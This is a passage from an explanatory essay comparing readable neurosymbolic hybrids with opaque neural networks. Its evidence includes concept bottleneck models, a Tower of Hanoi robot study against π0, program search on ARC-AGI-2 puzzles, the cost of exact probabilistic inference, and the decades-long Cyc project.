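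The claim that one patch "looks like" another is weak because the network measures similarity between lists of numbers that its opaque layers produce. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that compressing an image, or changing it too slightly for a person to notice, could alter which patches the network treated as similar. So even when a user sees a wing in both patches, the network may have matched them for another reason.

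Rudin's argument suggests that a hybrid's rule should not itself reduce accuracy much, provided the symbols capture what matters. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models provide mixed evidence. Their best models for grading x-rays had a typical error of 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. But their best model for identifying birds was wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

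But by Rudin's standard, the car that must stop is only partly interpretable, because its pedestrian detector is a black box. If the symbols are already in a table, a developer can use a short list of rules without a neural network. Hybrids are therefore most useful where a machine has to recognize things before it can apply a rule to them.

### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play a version of the Tower of Hanoi. The arm must move a stack of blocks from the left platform to the right, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. It can use a middle platform along the way. Moving n blocks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three blocks need at least seven moves and four need at least fifteen.

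The hybrid works in three stages:

1. From 50 demonstrations of single blocks being stacked, with labels that people had supplied, a solver works out the symbols and the rule for a legal move.
2. A planning program uses the rule to find a sequence of moves that reaches the goal.
3. One network locates the blocks in the camera images, and others control the arm as it reaches, grasps and releases.

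*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the method, includes such a rule. In words, block A may move from B onto C if A is on B, nothing is on top of A or C, and C is larger than A. A, B and C are variables, so the rule also covers a fourth block.

The competing model was π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Duggan and colleagues trained it further on 300 recordings of the game. One version received only the instruction to play, and a second received the steps of a correct plan, one at a time.

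| | Hybrid | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, never seen in training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy used in training (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |

The hybrid won easily, but planning explains only part of the difference. If moves succeed or fail independently, a system that completes one move 87% of the time will complete seven in a row 38% of the time (0.87⁷), close to the 34% that π0 achieved. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid, which achieved 95%. This is only a rough guide, because π0 tended either to fail early or to finish the game. But it fits the judgement of Duggan and colleagues that π0 failed mainly because it handled the blocks badly, a problem that a correct plan could not fix.

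If π0's only errors had been in handling the blocks, it would have finished about 12% of four-block games (0.87¹⁵), but it finished none of 50. Both versions seemed to repeat the movements of the three-block game, whose first move takes the top block to the wrong platform when there are four blocks. The hybrid's rule gave it a real advantage here.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomed the study but called the hybrid "purpose-built" and wanted a general system that could work out what each situation requires. His description is not entirely accurate, since nobody wrote the rules of the game into the hybrid and it never saw anyone play. But the researchers had trained its detector on these blocks, and the task has only a handful of objects and one exact rule. They had also left on a default setting in π0's training software that did not suit their data,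 though they report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern.

π0's score is not a fixed limit for neural robots either. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reports that further training by trial and error raised a different vision-language-action model's score from 17.3% to 97.6% on a standard set of long tasks. This shows that better training can fix poor execution. But the tasks did not include the Tower of Hanoi, so the result does not show whether such training can teach a rule that extends to more blocks.

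A hybrid can also work without a specially trained detector. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) uses a general vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to identify the symbols in a scene and a search program to plan. This approach did far better than asking such models to plan directly, in tasks that included stacking blocks, kitchen work and the Tower of Hanoi.

Someone inspecting the Hanoi robot could read in its plan why it moved the red block to the middle platform. If the robot dropped the block, the plan would show which move failed but not why the grip failed.

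### Puzzles and open-ended tasks

The Tower of Hanoi has one rule, which a learner can find in a few demonstrations, but each visual puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 has a different rule. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, with one grid from before a change and one from after, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) introduces AlexNot, which attempts these puzzles without a neural network. It repeatedly varies and selects small programs, looking for a short one that reproduces the examples. "Mirror the grid", for example, is much shorter than a list of every coloured square. The winning program is an explanation that a person can read.

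AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles. Each took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, lists scores of 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% for the three best entries of 2025, at $0.20 a puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much. Those entries were tested on private puzzles, whereas developers can study the public ones, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

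A year later, 13% is a very low score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and the best reached 91.25%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). ARC Prize normally tests commercial models on a separate, semi-private set, but different puzzles could hardly explain the gap of more than 80 points between 13% and Astra's score.

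Neural models can be low-cost too. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. AlexNot's creators combined it with the winning neural entry of 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. AlexNot does show, as they argue, that readable reasoning can make some progress on such puzzles.

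Opaque models have also done better on everyday language tasks. Delvecchio and colleagues compared hybrids from papers published up to 2024 with neural rivals on seven tasks, and the hybrids trailed on five. The largest gap, 20 points, was in checking factual claims, where the hybrid had learned from a small set of labelled examples while its rival could learn from unlabelled text. One of the hybrids' two wins came from easier marking, because the hybrid got credit if either of its top two answers was right, while GPT-3.5 had only one try. The other was a clear win of 10.8 points at identifying how the people and things named in a long document are related. Rules help with this task because the evidence is often spread over several sentences.

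### Why exact calculation gets expensive

A hybrid as accurate as its rivals may still take too long to run. The car's inference layer goes through only four combinations, but 100 yes-or-no symbols would have about 10³⁰, far too many to list.

Computer scientists call the car's calculation weighted model counting, which means adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy a formula. Marra and colleagues point out that the exact version is #P-hard. No known method is fast on every formula, and finding one would also give a fast way to solve a large family of hard search problems. Finding a single combination that satisfies the formula is often much easier, and solvers can do it for some problems with millions of variables.

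Many formulas have a structure that makes the sum manageable. Five handwritten digits, for instance, have 100,000 possible readings. A program that adds them can take the digits one at a time and keep only the probability of each running total, instead of multiplying out the probability of every reading. After four digits there are 37 possible totals, from 0 to 36, and the whole calculation takes fewer than 1,000 multiplications. The shortcut works because the earlier digits affect the answer only through their total.

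DeepProbLog tries to reduce computation in this way when it compiles a formula into a diagram. If the rules connect the symbols in more complicated ways, there may be no short summary, and the diagram can grow exponentially. Marra and colleagues describe software that runs such diagrams faster on graphics chips, but this does not keep the diagrams from growing.

The alternative is to approximate, and each method has a different drawback. A program can draw combinations at random and count how many satisfy the rule. This works well for common events but badly for rare ones. If a dangerous combination has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 random draws will miss it 99% of the time.

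Other methods calculate a range that is certain to contain the exact answer and narrow it until time runs out. For the car, the most probable combination is a red light without a pedestrian, at 0.72. Checking that combination is enough to show that the probability of a stop is at least 0.72. If the car stops whenever the probability is above 0.5, it can brake before the program checks the other three combinations. The trace would be shorter than the full table and still correct.

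A third approach trains a neural network to predict the result of the exact calculation. The network is fast once trained, but if the finished system relies on it, an opaque step replaces a readable one. The system is much easier to inspect if developers approximate only during training and use an exact solver to make decisions, as in some of the systems Marra and colleagues describe.

### Four decades of writing knowledge by hand

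Rules that people write by hand don't get cheaper the way computers do. Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of US technology companies. His team set out to write down the common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as the fact that people who die stay dead. He expected that after about a decade Cyc would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading. The project became a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc still depended on rules that people had written.

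In a 2025 essay on Cyc's history, the writer Yuxi Liu estimated that Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is only $8 for each of its 25 million axioms, but a subject needs a great many axioms. In Project Halo, a trial in the early 2000s, Cycorp and two other teams each translated about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into logic so that their programs could answer questions from an advanced school exam. The best results were roughly equivalent to a pass. The organizers put the cost at about $10,000 a page. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million.

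It is hard to establish what Cyc achieved for the money. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt saw a demonstration in 1994. When asked for a picture of someone relaxing, Cyc reasoned from facts that people had entered about its pictures and found a picture of three men in beachwear holding surfboards. But it could not answer several elementary questions that Pratt had brought. Cycorp later found paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, but it seldom entered public tests. Davis and Marcus, who admire the project's aims, wrote in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do.

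Some hand-written rules are worth the effort. The car's rule took one sentence, and a bank already has its lending policy in writing. Cyc was expensive because Lenat wanted it to cover everything.

Language models have since made it possible to draft rules far faster than Cycorp's staff could, as Lenat and Marcus hoped. People would still have to check the drafts before readers could rely on them. At one minute per axiom, checking 25 million would take more than 400,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person.

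### Where readable hybrids can compete

A readable hybrid works well for tasks that have exact rules and few kinds of object, and that require many correct steps in a row. Factory assembly and checking documents against a written policy are plausible examples. In such work the hybrid may be more accurate and cheaper to run than a large network, so users give up nothing to get a readable plan. Hybrids do badly when a task draws on knowledge that nobody has written down or on patterns that have no names. On puzzles like ARC-AGI-2, opaque models are so far ahead that few users would accept a hybrid's lower accuracy in exchange for readability.

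Between these extremes, a small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if people use the trace to correct mistakes. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model misidentified about 20% of birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. If nobody can correct the ordinary network, users of the bottleneck model would match its accuracy by correcting one in eight of the model's mistakes without adding any of their own. It is uncertain whether they would manage that, because people often overlook the faults of models they can read.

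Hybrids would have a much wider range of uses if one could drive through real street scenes as well as the best opaque network given the same data, using symbols that also matched people's labels in unfamiliar cities. On the dashcam images, DeepProbLog is still a long way from this. Conversely, if a neural robot that had practised only with three blocks could solve towers of four, five and six as reliably as the hybrid and with as little energy, a developer's only reason to choose the hybrid would be its readable plan.
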